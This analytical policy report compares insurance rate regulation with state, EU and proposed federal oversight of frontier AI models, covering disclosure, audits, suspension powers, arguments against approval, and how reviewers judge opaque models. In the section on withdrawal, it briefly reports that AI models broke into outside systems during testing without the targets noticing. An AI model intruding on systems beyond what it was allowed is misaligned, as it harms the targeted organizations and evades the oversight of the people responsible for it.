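Flex bands let a department save its full review for large rate changes. This triage works because a small error usually does little damage. But under a 5 percent band, three increases of 4.9 percent compound to 15.4 percent, so a sensible band limits the total change over a year. A band on the average change can also miss a much larger increase for some drivers.

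### Three state laws without a stop button

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments.

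Some information goes to the state directly. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

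New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar disclosures, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and imposes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It puts an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also reviews the state's insurance rates. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

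Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish redacted audit reports and report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

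None of these laws lets an official delay, refuse or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer meets its requirements, but the developer writes many of them. An insurance department with the same powers could punish a company for departing from its own rate manual but could do nothing about the rates in it. The fines are also small. California's maximum for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A refund order makes an insurer return what it gained, but a capped fine may be much less than a developer earned by releasing early.

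Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that matching state laws can create a national standard for disclosure and audits, but that states shouldn't make national security decisions or run highly technical reviews. Federal experts have the classified access and the staff for that work. This is a good argument for giving the federal government the power to stop a release, but Congress has not created that power.

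### The European version

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to file-and-use than any of the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice is usually due before release. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

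These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer can release a model without waiting for an answer from the Commission, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The filing requirement is weaker than these review powers, because the Act lets a developer keep most of its technical evidence until the Commission asks for it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to send a safety report at about the time of release.

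### Three proposals for Washington

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to disclose publicly what CAISI's evaluation found and how they responded, but it would not include a veto. It also has something like a flex band, because an updated model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold. The blueprint is still only a company's proposal, and it would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear before the federal system could replace them.

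In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The plan would thus move from voluntary filing to prior approval. It makes sense to let reviewers practice before they get a veto, but Hassabis doesn't specify who decides that the tests are good enough, or what happens if the reviewers run late.

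The Trump administration considered a body of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order circulated inside the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had gone no further. On September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The accord has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

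The most detailed version of the middle course is a bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override state rules on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It grew out of a separate 269-page draft they released in June, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

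Under the bill, a developer must publish a risk report before or when it releases a model, as in California. The largest developers must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The state laws set no such standard. But the bill doesn't penalize a developer for falling short of its standard, as long as the developer responds to the verifier and files the required reports.

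Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days, but only when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. A suspended model could return simply because the Secretary did nothing, whereas a disapproved insurance rate normally stays disapproved until the company files a better one.

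The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Mythos for that reason. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before a House committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by the middle of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

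| Law or proposal | Status | Must the developer file evidence before release? | Must it wait? | Can the regulator reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-and-use insurance | In force in many states | Yes | No, or only briefly | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publishes a report by release day | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Publishes a report by release day | No | No |
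| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | Publishes a report by release day | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notifies the Commission; most evidence on request | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Yes, through a CAISI evaluation | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal; related executive order stalled | Voluntary at first, then required | Not at first; later until it passes | Not specified |
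| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House in September 2026 | Publishes a report by release day | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

### When withdrawal works

Filing first and reviewing afterwards depends on being able to undo a release, which requires someone to notice the harm. An insurer's mistake shows up in its claims data within a year or two, but harm from an AI model can go unnoticed. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and that some of the targeted organizations never noticed. A regulator who depends on incident reports will miss anything the developer has overlooked or concealed.

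Under file-and-use, competition also restrains insurers, because customers can switch if rates are too high. But the people a dangerous AI model might harm may never have used it, so they can't put pressure on its developer by switching to a competitor. One of the main reasons states had for relaxing prior approval is therefore weaker for AI, and restraining developers depends more on regulators and courts.

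A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so once a regulator finds a problem, the developer can cut off every user at once, or only the users or functions causing it. That may make a hosted model even easier to withdraw than an insurance rate. For many hosted models this is a strong argument for the middle course, especially since waiting has drawbacks here too. Lehane argues that the people who defend computer networks need the best models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

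The argument fails when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. To reach such copies, the FRONTIER Act extends a suspension to modified versions of the model. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, and the government may not know who they are.

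A flex band sorts rate changes by size, but for frontier models it would make more sense to sort changes by whether the developer can reverse them. A small update to a hosted model could go ahead with only a filing, while publishing the same model's weights would need prior approval. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new public report, but the developer could still publish the report and the weights at the same time.

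## The case against government approval

Under file-and-use and its AI counterparts, an official still decides whether a product is acceptable. Some people would remove that official because they think that competition, lawsuits and concern for reputation already restrain most companies, and that a government with power over releases will tend to misuse it. Illinois ran its insurance market on roughly this theory for more than fifty years. In 2026 several think tanks and an adviser to President Trump made a similar argument about AI.

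### Illinois without a rating law

Illinois deregulated auto and home insurance rates by accident. The state adopted prior approval in 1947 and replaced it with file-and-use in 1970. The new law was due to expire in August 1971, and legislators neglected to extend it, according to an opinion piece in Insurance Journal (2023). After that, insurers could charge drivers and homeowners whatever they would pay. Shapo (2003), a former director of the state's insurance department, notes in *Shopping for a Solution* that the insurance code did not even forbid excessive rates.

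The case against government approval of insurance rates starts with the fact that a regulator can't make cars cheaper to repair or drivers less distracted. If insurers compete, their prices are already close to their costs, and a department that forces prices lower will drive companies out or make them turn away risky customers. Rate review can therefore save customers money only where insurers have enough market power to charge well above cost.

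Illinois insurers don't seem to have had that power. In 2021, 230 companies offered car insurance in the state, and the market scored 1,224 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. At the time, federal antitrust agencies classed markets as moderately concentrated starting at 1,500. Eight companies of equal size would score 1,250, so the market was somewhat less competitive than the count of 230 suggests, but eight serious competitors are plenty for a driver to choose from. *Insurance Journal* also reports that car insurance cost 15.5 percent less in Illinois than the national average. That could reflect cheaper claims as easily as better policy. Consumer advocates, including Hunter, Feltner and Heller (2013) in *What Works*, draw the opposite lesson from comparing states, and this report discusses that evidence later.

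Shapo also notes that states first regulated rates to keep them from falling too low, because price wars had left fire insurers unable to pay claims after big fires. States now protect solvency more directly, with capital requirements, audits and guaranty funds, so he thinks the original reason for reviewing rates no longer applies. He would move the money spent on rate review to policing solvency and handling complaints. He would also have the department report regularly on whether the market was competitive, and allow file-and-use review if it was not.

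Illinois gave up the experiment on August 4, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed two laws that forbid excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates for home and car insurance. A little more than a year earlier, State Farm had announced an average increase of 27.2 percent for Illinois homeowners (Hancock, 2026, *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*). Three insurance associations objected that the state was moving toward a rigid approval system like California's.

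Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0752*, which covers home insurance, a filed rate stays in use while the department reviews it. The department has 60 days from a complete filing to object, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats the rate as compliant. *Public Act 104-0753*, which covers car insurance, allows 40 days. Both laws forbid extensions and waivers, so the department can't ask for more time as California's does. The department loses the case if it takes too long to hold or decide a hearing. If it wins, it can order rebates. These file-and-use rules, with their strict deemer provision, apply to filings made from July 1, 2027.

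Pritzker said he signed because insurers that tell customers an increase is necessary "should be able to prove why", a reason that did not depend on showing that competition had failed. State Farm could reply that it had cut its Illinois car insurance premiums by an average of 15 percent in 2025, which is what competition is supposed to produce. But a homeowner whose bill has just gone up by 27 percent also wants an explanation, and competition doesn't require insurers to give one.

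### Competition, reputation and lawsuits

The closest AI version of this argument comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, notes that Anthropic found Mythos's hacking abilities through its own tests and held the model back without a government order. It gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defenses. Lyons argues that developers know their models best and have commercial reasons to be careful. When they fail, the argument continues, injured people can sue, and each case shows which capabilities and design choices cause harm. Industry standards can then develop from experience instead of conjecture.

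That is an attractive way to regulate ordinary harms, because a court can examine an injury that has happened instead of having to predict one, as an agency must. But the Mythos example shows restraint by only one company, and its chief executive has since concluded that voluntary restraint is not enough.

A more basic limit of lawsuits is that a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. Fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to spend up to $50 million on removing a risk that would be worth $2 billion to remove. Insurance against such claims helps only up to the limit of the policy.

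Insurance regulators know this problem well. After the Chicago and Boston fires of the 1870s, about 75 percent of the country's fire insurers went bankrupt, according to a study that Shapo quotes, leaving customers with valid claims that the companies could not pay. Illinois could later leave prices to the market because it still regulated solvency. Legislators could similarly require AI developers to hold capital against the harm their models might do, which would strengthen the case for relying on lawsuits. But this would not help much if a catastrophe caused more damage than any company could pay for.

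### What reviewers can know

Lyons's second objection is that a government reviewer will know less than the developer, and that even the developer doesn't know enough. A drug's risks may be complicated, but they are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed. A language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs. A government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security" if the model's own developer can't predict its failures.

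In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, makes a related complaint about speed. Developing a model often takes months, while FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Castro would prefer to give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers.

An insurance reviewer also knows less than the company's actuaries. Review works anyway, because the reviewer only has to spot assumptions that look odd and make the company defend them. So an agency's lack of knowledge is a good reason for it not to certify a model as "safe", but a weaker reason against requiring test results and rejecting models that do badly. People who prefer lawsuits face the same objection, since judges and juries know even less and rule after the damage is done.

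The objection is still partly right, though. An agency that refuses a harmless AI model may never learn of its mistake, because nobody can observe what the model would have done. Officials also tend to hear more about harmful products they approved than about useful ones they refused. Both effects push reviewers toward too much caution, and the company's greater knowledge doesn't correct for them.

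Castro also doubts that approval would reach the models that matter. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, and anyone can download the ones whose weights developers publish abroad. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for a mandatory review that would cover any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. This would cover a foreign company selling a hosted service to Americans, much as a state regulates insurers based elsewhere. It would do little to stop Americans from downloading weights from a foreign website, so Castro is largely right on this point.

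### Discretion and political pressure

Insurers have long complained that reviewers invent requirements no legislature passed. The NAIC's white paper on predictive models drew this complaint while regulators were still drafting it. The R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, told the drafters that they were proposing rating standards that no state's review process used. NAMIC, the trade association of mutual (policyholder-owned) insurers, made a more legal argument in March 2020.

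NAMIC objected above all to a request that insurers go beyond correlation and explain how each characteristic is related to risk. In NAMIC's view, an insurer can justify charging drivers with poor credit more, for example, by showing that they file more claims, and courts have rejected any further requirement to show a cause. The draft white paper also told reviewers to look for proxies, meaning characteristics that stand in for a prohibited one such as race. NAMIC held that this introduced a ban on unintentional discrimination, which only a legislature could enact. It thought the paper probably amounted to an improperly issued regulation.

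R Street worried about trade secrets too. The draft encouraged reviewers to ask for raw data, apparently to reproduce a model's results, and it left regulators to decide when confidentiality was appropriate. R Street warned that vendors would stop investing in models they could not protect, and might withdraw existing ones. It wanted regulators to review the rates rather than the models.

Some departments acted before the text was final. According to the R Street Institute's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, reviewers in Washington State began asking insurers for every formula and rating factor in their credit-based models, relying on a 17-year-old statute that had not changed. R Street calls such practices "desk drawer rules".

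Defenders of the review reply that the NAIC's guidance binds no insurer, and that reviewers had good reason to ask for explanations because a correlation can be due to chance. A state can also read a trade secret without publishing it. But an insurer waiting for approval has little desire to go to court over one question. It will usually answer, so the question has the effect of a rule. The complaint about procedure is therefore stronger than the complaint about what reviewers wanted to know.

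Rate regulation as a whole has also drifted from its original purpose. Shapo writes that states created it to keep prices high enough for insurers to survive, and later used it to hold prices down for voters. Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, fears a similar drift in AI. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel writes that China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing. But Loesel also says the 2023 rules already required registration and a security assessment before deployment. The example is therefore better evidence of what officials may demand once they can block a model than of a harmless registry turning into a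 licensing system.

An American administration might also be tempted to use approval power for political ends. Loesel warns that a condition about cyberweapons could become a demand that a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government had been able to hold up all of the company's frontier models.

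The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without an approval law, while fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing it to the other's. It proposes a statute that would allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review.

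In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, expects any vetting agency to suffer from capture and politics, yet considers the current informal process worse than a formal one. The government gave Anthropic a justification based on verbal evidence, and the company had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. An agency acting under a statute would have to publish reasons and face appeals. Doing without an approval law leaves the government's other powers in place, so the argument from discretion should compare discretion with written limits to discretion without them. Third Way, from the other side, concedes that politicized review could let more dangerous models onto the market.

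### Who gains from an approval rule

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as an industry turning regulation to its private benefit at the public's expense. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He repeated the accusation when Amodei published his latest proposal. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

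The economic argument that review would favor large developers is sound. A $20 million review would cost 4 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Large developers already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes.

Insurance offers a better example of regulatory capture than critics of AI licensing usually give. After 1945, members of the rating bureaus used prior approval against independent insurers that wanted to charge less, often successfully challenging their filed rates as inadequate. A rule meant to protect customers from insurer insolvency thus shielded established companies from price competition. An AI law that let developers contest each other's releases on safety grounds would invite the same tactic. Something similar may already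 be possible, since Londoño notes that another private entity raised the claims about Fable's safeguards that preceded the June controls.

Legislators can answer part of the charge with thresholds. Anthropic's June framework would exempt all but the largest developers, which would spare nearly all the businesses Sacks describes. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts more small developers leaves more of that risk unaddressed.

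A rule also isn't wrong just because a company would profit from it. State Farm and Allstate gained when states relaxed prior approval, and so did many of their customers. A proposal's details, particularly who pays for review and whether a new company can pass it, are better evidence of capture than its sponsor's motives.

### What the Constitution allows

Castro thinks releasing an AI model is more like publishing than like selling a drug, and the United States has long rejected government approval of what people publish. If courts agree, Congress could not simply copy an insurance statute. An insurer that challenged rate regulation in 1914 argued that the state was taking its property, and the Supreme Court ruled for the state, in part because insurers were then setting prices together. An AI developer could also raise the First Amendment.

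Mark and Scher (2025) examine that challenge in *Governing AI R&D*. They want approval rules to survive in court, which makes the obstacles they identify more credible. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, because those instruct a machine. They think it would likely protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech, so they advise legislators to assume strong protection.

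On that assumption, a licensing law is an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts allow one only if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A law that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, without regard to its content, does not need these safeguards.

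Content also determines how strictly a court will review the tests themselves. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest, while a rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a bioweapon, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling one. Mark and Scher think some safety tests could meet even this stricter standard. They cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, although the government had not shown that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack.

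Congress would have to authorize government approval of AI models, because an agency can't give itself a power this large. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the White House can't either, and proposed voluntary testing instead. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

A deemer would help an approval law meet the requirement for prompt decisions. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because Proposition 103 places it on the company. If courts treat releasing a model as protected speech and apply the full set of safeguards, Congress could still require a developer to submit evidence, but the government would have to prove that the model should stay off the market.

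## Can a reviewer judge an opaque model from its documents?

Whoever bears the burden of proof, a reviewer works mostly from documents the company wrote. Insurance departments rarely rebuild an insurer's model, and few agencies could afford to retrain a frontier AI model to check it. Review therefore depends on asking the right questions and recognizing bad answers. State insurance regulators have written down their questions in unusual detail, which makes it possible to see what a reviewer can and cannot learn from documents.

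### The NAIC's list of questions

In its 2020 white paper on predictive models, the NAIC recommends four "best practices" to reviewers:

- Make sure that the rating factors produce lawful rates.
- Understand the data and review every aspect of the model, including its assumptions and adjustments.
- Find out how the model fits into the rating plan and improves it.
- Leave room for competition and innovation, which includes protecting insurers' secrets and finishing in reasonable time.

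It is hard to review every aspect of a model quickly, so the NAIC ranks its questions, and most filings need only some of them. An appendix sorts 79 items of information about GLMs into four levels. One of the basic items concerns holdout data, which is kept out of model building and used only to test the finished model.

| Level | Items | When the reviewer needs them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
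| 1 | 33 | To begin a review | Data sources, list of variables, results on holdout data, reasons for changing the model's factors |
| 2 | 23 | To continue with any but the most basic models | How each variable relates to risk, how much customers' bills will change |
| 3 | 15 | When Levels 1 and 2 leave a concern unresolved | A "rational explanation" for each variable, correlations between variables |
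| 4 | 8 | When the concern survives Level 3, usually because it is serious | Variables the insurer tried and rejected, claims data for each category, access to the modelers |

The NAIC estimates that insurers should already have internal documentation for more than half of the list. About a quarter of the items would take a little analysis to produce, and another quarter would take more. That seems reasonable for a large insurer whose own modelers had to make most of these decisions anyway. An insurer that bought its model from a vendor may have much less on file.

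The NAIC doesn't intend to require every item in every filing, though it notes that prior-approval states often already demand answers to many of the items.

### One factor through the four levels

NAIC's *Increasing Speed to Market* (2022), a training presentation on preparing filings, uses an example to show how the levels work. An insurer currently uses a rating factor of 0.900 for one group of drivers. Its new model indicates 0.704, and the insurer proposes 0.800. The factor applies to bodily injury coverage, which pays people the driver hurts.

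The NAIC doesn't say who the drivers are, so suppose they have short commutes. Suppose also that a driver with a factor of 1.000 pays $500 for this coverage. A driver with a short commute now pays $450, would pay $352 if the insurer followed its model, and will pay $400 under the filing.

At Level 1, the NAIC wants to see the three numbers side by side, with a memo explaining any departure from the model. The reviewer first checks the direction of the change. A move from 0.900 to 0.800 passes because it is toward the model's 0.704. A proposed factor of 0.950 would need a special justification. The reviewer then asks why the insurer stopped about halfway.

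The insurer might answer that it has little data on short commutes. The reviewer can check this from the standard error, which measures how uncertain the model's estimate is. The model's coefficient is the natural logarithm of 0.704, or −0.351. If the standard error is 0.15, the 95 percent confidence interval for the factor is

e^(−0.351 ± 1.96 × 0.15), or 0.52 to 0.94.

The data are then consistent with both 0.704 and 0.800. The insurer could explain 0.800 as a weighted average of the new estimate and the current factor, with about half the weight on each: 0.51 × 0.704 + 0.49 × 0.900 = 0.800. But if the standard error is only 0.03, the interval runs from 0.66 to 0.75. The proposed factor is outside that interval, so the insurer needs a better reason for it.

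The insurer might instead say that it wants to avoid sudden changes in people's bills. In the same NAIC example, another group has a current factor of 1.100, an indicated factor of 1.309 and a proposed factor of 1.200. Following the model would raise that group's premiums by 19 percent, but the filing raises them by 9 percent. Many reviewers would probably accept this, especially if the insurer planned to make the rest of the increase later. But the NAIC warns that some states may consider this unfairly discriminatory, because it weakens the connection between premiums and expected costs. Here the short commuters would pay 14 percent more than the model indicates, and the other group would pay 8 percent less.

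At Level 2, the reviewer asks how the variable relates to risk. An answer of a sentence or two should be enough, such as "People who spend less time in traffic have fewer chances to hurt someone."

Most reviews of a factor this ordinary should end there. A reviewer would go on to Level 3 if, for example, the factor seemed to measure wealth because short commutes were common mainly in wealthy neighborhoods. The insurer would then have to show how strongly its variables correlate with one another. It would also have to give a rational explanation. The NAIC defines this as a "plausible narrative" that connects the variable to real-world circumstances or behavior in terms an educated layperson can readily understand.

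The adopted text partly addresses NAMIC's objection to the draft by describing proof of causation as "neither practical nor expected". An insurer with no explanation faces more scrutiny, but the NAIC doesn't tell states to refuse its filing. In the 2022 training, the NAIC asked insurers to support their explanations with research and not to offer the statistical result itself as the explanation. The white paper's example of a variable that needs explaining is murder or theft data used to predict wind damage.

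Plausible explanations are easy to invent, which weakens this test. If people with short commutes turned out to have more accidents, an insurer could say that they drive on busy city streets. A rational explanation therefore helps screen out strange variables, but it is weak evidence that a variable predicts anything. The NAIC also recommends it because it helps a regulator defend an approved factor to a consumer, a legislator or the media.

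At Level 4, the NAIC lets reviewers ask which variables the insurer considered and dropped, because the finished model doesn't show this and it affects how to interpret a p-value. A p-value of 0.001 means that a worthless variable would look this good only once in a thousand tries. That is impressive if the insurer tested one variable. But if it tested 1,000 unrelated, worthless ones, the chance that at least one would look this good is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent.

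Reviewers can also compare the model with the raw claims data. If short commuters' claims cost 0.65 times the average before any adjustment, a modeled factor of 0.704 looks sensible. If their claims cost 1.20 times the average, the reviewer should ask which other characteristic reversed the result.

Some objections have simpler causes, such as unexplained abbreviations. The NAIC's trainers asked insurers to spell out every abbreviation, because reviewers "have to ask" what each one means even if they already know.

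### Models without a factor table

This exchange was possible because a GLM gives each group its own factor. A GLM with 15 characteristics, each with five levels, needs only 75 factors to price 5^15, or about 30.5 billion, kinds of customer. This works because each factor stays the same whatever the customer's other characteristics are, unless the insurer deliberately adds an exception. More complex models often lack this property.

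The NAIC has adapted its list to several types of model. It adopted an appendix for tree-based models in 2022 and another for generalized additive models in 2023 (NAIC 2024). A third, NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024), covers regularized GLMs.

A regularized GLM is the closest to an ordinary one. In a common version, the lasso, the software chooses the coefficients that maximize

log-likelihood − λ × Σ|βⱼ|

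The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and λ sets the penalty for large coefficients. A higher λ pulls each coefficient toward zero, which moves its factor toward 1.00, unless the data strongly support a different value. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary GLM. The appendix therefore keeps the four levels and adds questions about why the insurer wants a penalty.

It also asks what the penalty pulls the factors toward, because an insurer can choose its currently approved factors instead of 1.00. Then the software might produce a short-commute factor of about 0.800, with no human adjustment to explain. The reviewer would have to question the choice of λ and the pull toward the old factor instead.

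A generalized additive model replaces a straight-line effect with a smooth curve, which an insurer can still draw. Tree-based models are harder to draw. A decision tree sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many such trees, while gradient boosting builds them in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers both methods. For tree-based and additive models, the 2022 training called for an example of how the insurer derives a rate and charts comparing predicted and actual losses.

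For neural networks and other unfamiliar types, the trainers wanted to know the model's assumptions and weaknesses, how the insurer tuned it, and which combinations of characteristics produce the highest predictions. They also asked for at least ten sample calculations from input to output. As models become harder to interpret, the NAIC relies more on demonstrations of what they do than on explanations of how they work.

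In July 2025 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, objected to draft NAIC checklists that asked for factor tables from complex models too. Its letter appears among the committee papers in NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025). A random forest or boosted model may contain thousands of trees, and none of them corresponds to a tree in the old model, so the current factors couldn't be compared with the new ones. Insurers also don't usually adjust individual factors in such models, so the indicated and proposed columns would always match. APCIA thought filing these columns would be "practical but meaningless". An insurer could print every tree, but APCIA doubted the printout would help anyone, and it expected factors from neural networks to mean even less to regulators.

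APCIA is right that a table can't summarize a model in which the effect of a short commute depends on everything else about the driver, though the companies it represents would also like shorter checklists. For such a model, reviewers need other evidence, and APCIA suggested letting insurers use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the characteristics that produced it.

The calculation is simple with two characteristics. Suppose a model predicts $1,000 for a standard driver, $1,200 for one with a recent accident, $800 for one with low mileage and $960 for one with both. The accident adds $200 when considered before mileage and $160 when considered after it. Its Shapley value is the average, $180. Low mileage gets −$220 by the same method, and the two values add up to −$40, the difference between this driver's prediction and the standard driver's. A reviewer can therefore see why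 this driver's prediction is $960. But the same accident may get a different value for the next driver, so a reviewer can't use Shapley values to calculate a new driver's premium, as they could with a table of factors.

Insurance regulators have mostly not had to review the most opaque kinds of model. Of the 60 models in the NAIC's tally for 2021–22, 46 were ordinary GLMs. The rest were four tree-based models, four additive models, three regularized GLMs, two neural networks and one Bayesian model. The tally covers only models that the NAIC's team reviewed for states, so it isn't a representative sample of filings, and complex models may have become more common since.

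According to NAIC (2021), insurers use neural networks mainly to turn images into scores. The score can then enter an ordinary rating plan as one more variable, so a reviewer who can't interpret the network can still limit its effect. If the factor for the score runs from 0.90 to 1.10, a completely wrong score can't move a premium more than 10 percent from the base. A frontier AI model has no such limit, because the network is the whole product and its output can be almost any text or action.

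### What Maryland found in Allstate's filing

An insurer may have a reasonable explanation for every part of its plan and still propose something unlawful. In 2013 Allstate told Maryland that nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying outdated premiums, according to The Markup (2020), which analyzed the filing together with Consumer Reports. Allstate had a new model of these customers' risk, but to avoid shocking them, it proposed to move each premium only part of the way toward the new price, using an algorithm it called a retention model.

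This sounds like the case of the insurer that filed 0.800 instead of 0.704, but Maryland's regulators asked for more information, and Allstate sent thousands of pages that included the effect on each customer. According to the risk model, two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County both needed increases of about $1,166 every six months. The one paying $3,611 would have paid $706 more, and the one paying $1,885 would have paid $86 more. In general, Allstate capped increases at 20 percent for customers who already paid the most and at 5 percent for others. It capped decreases at half a percent, so a man whose premium should have fallen by $3,772 would have saved $26.

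Maryland refused the filing in May 2014, objecting that Allstate's limits did not treat people with similar risks equally. The limits varied among people due the same increase, whereas an insurer that reduces a price change by the same proportion for everyone in a risk group can at least argue that it is moving prices toward cost. Louisiana's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, said that the version filed there charged customers more if they were unlikely to leave. Allstate told The Markup that its rating plans comply with the law and that the analysis was misleading because the company never used the Maryland plan.

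At least ten other states allowed Allstate plans that mentioned a retention model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these plans worked the same way, because none of the hundreds of other filings the journalists examined contained data on individual customers. New Mexico had approved its filing without review. Piazza said insurers "just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

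Allstate argued that Georgia should approve its algorithm because each variable in it was legal, but Georgia rejected it. A reviewer who checks variables one at a time could miss discrimination that results from how the plan combines them. The NAIC's later white paper includes questions that might expose it, such as a Level 2 request for the distribution of premium changes. But reviewers following the white paper wouldn't routinely request every customer's result, which is what revealed the problem in Allstate's plan.

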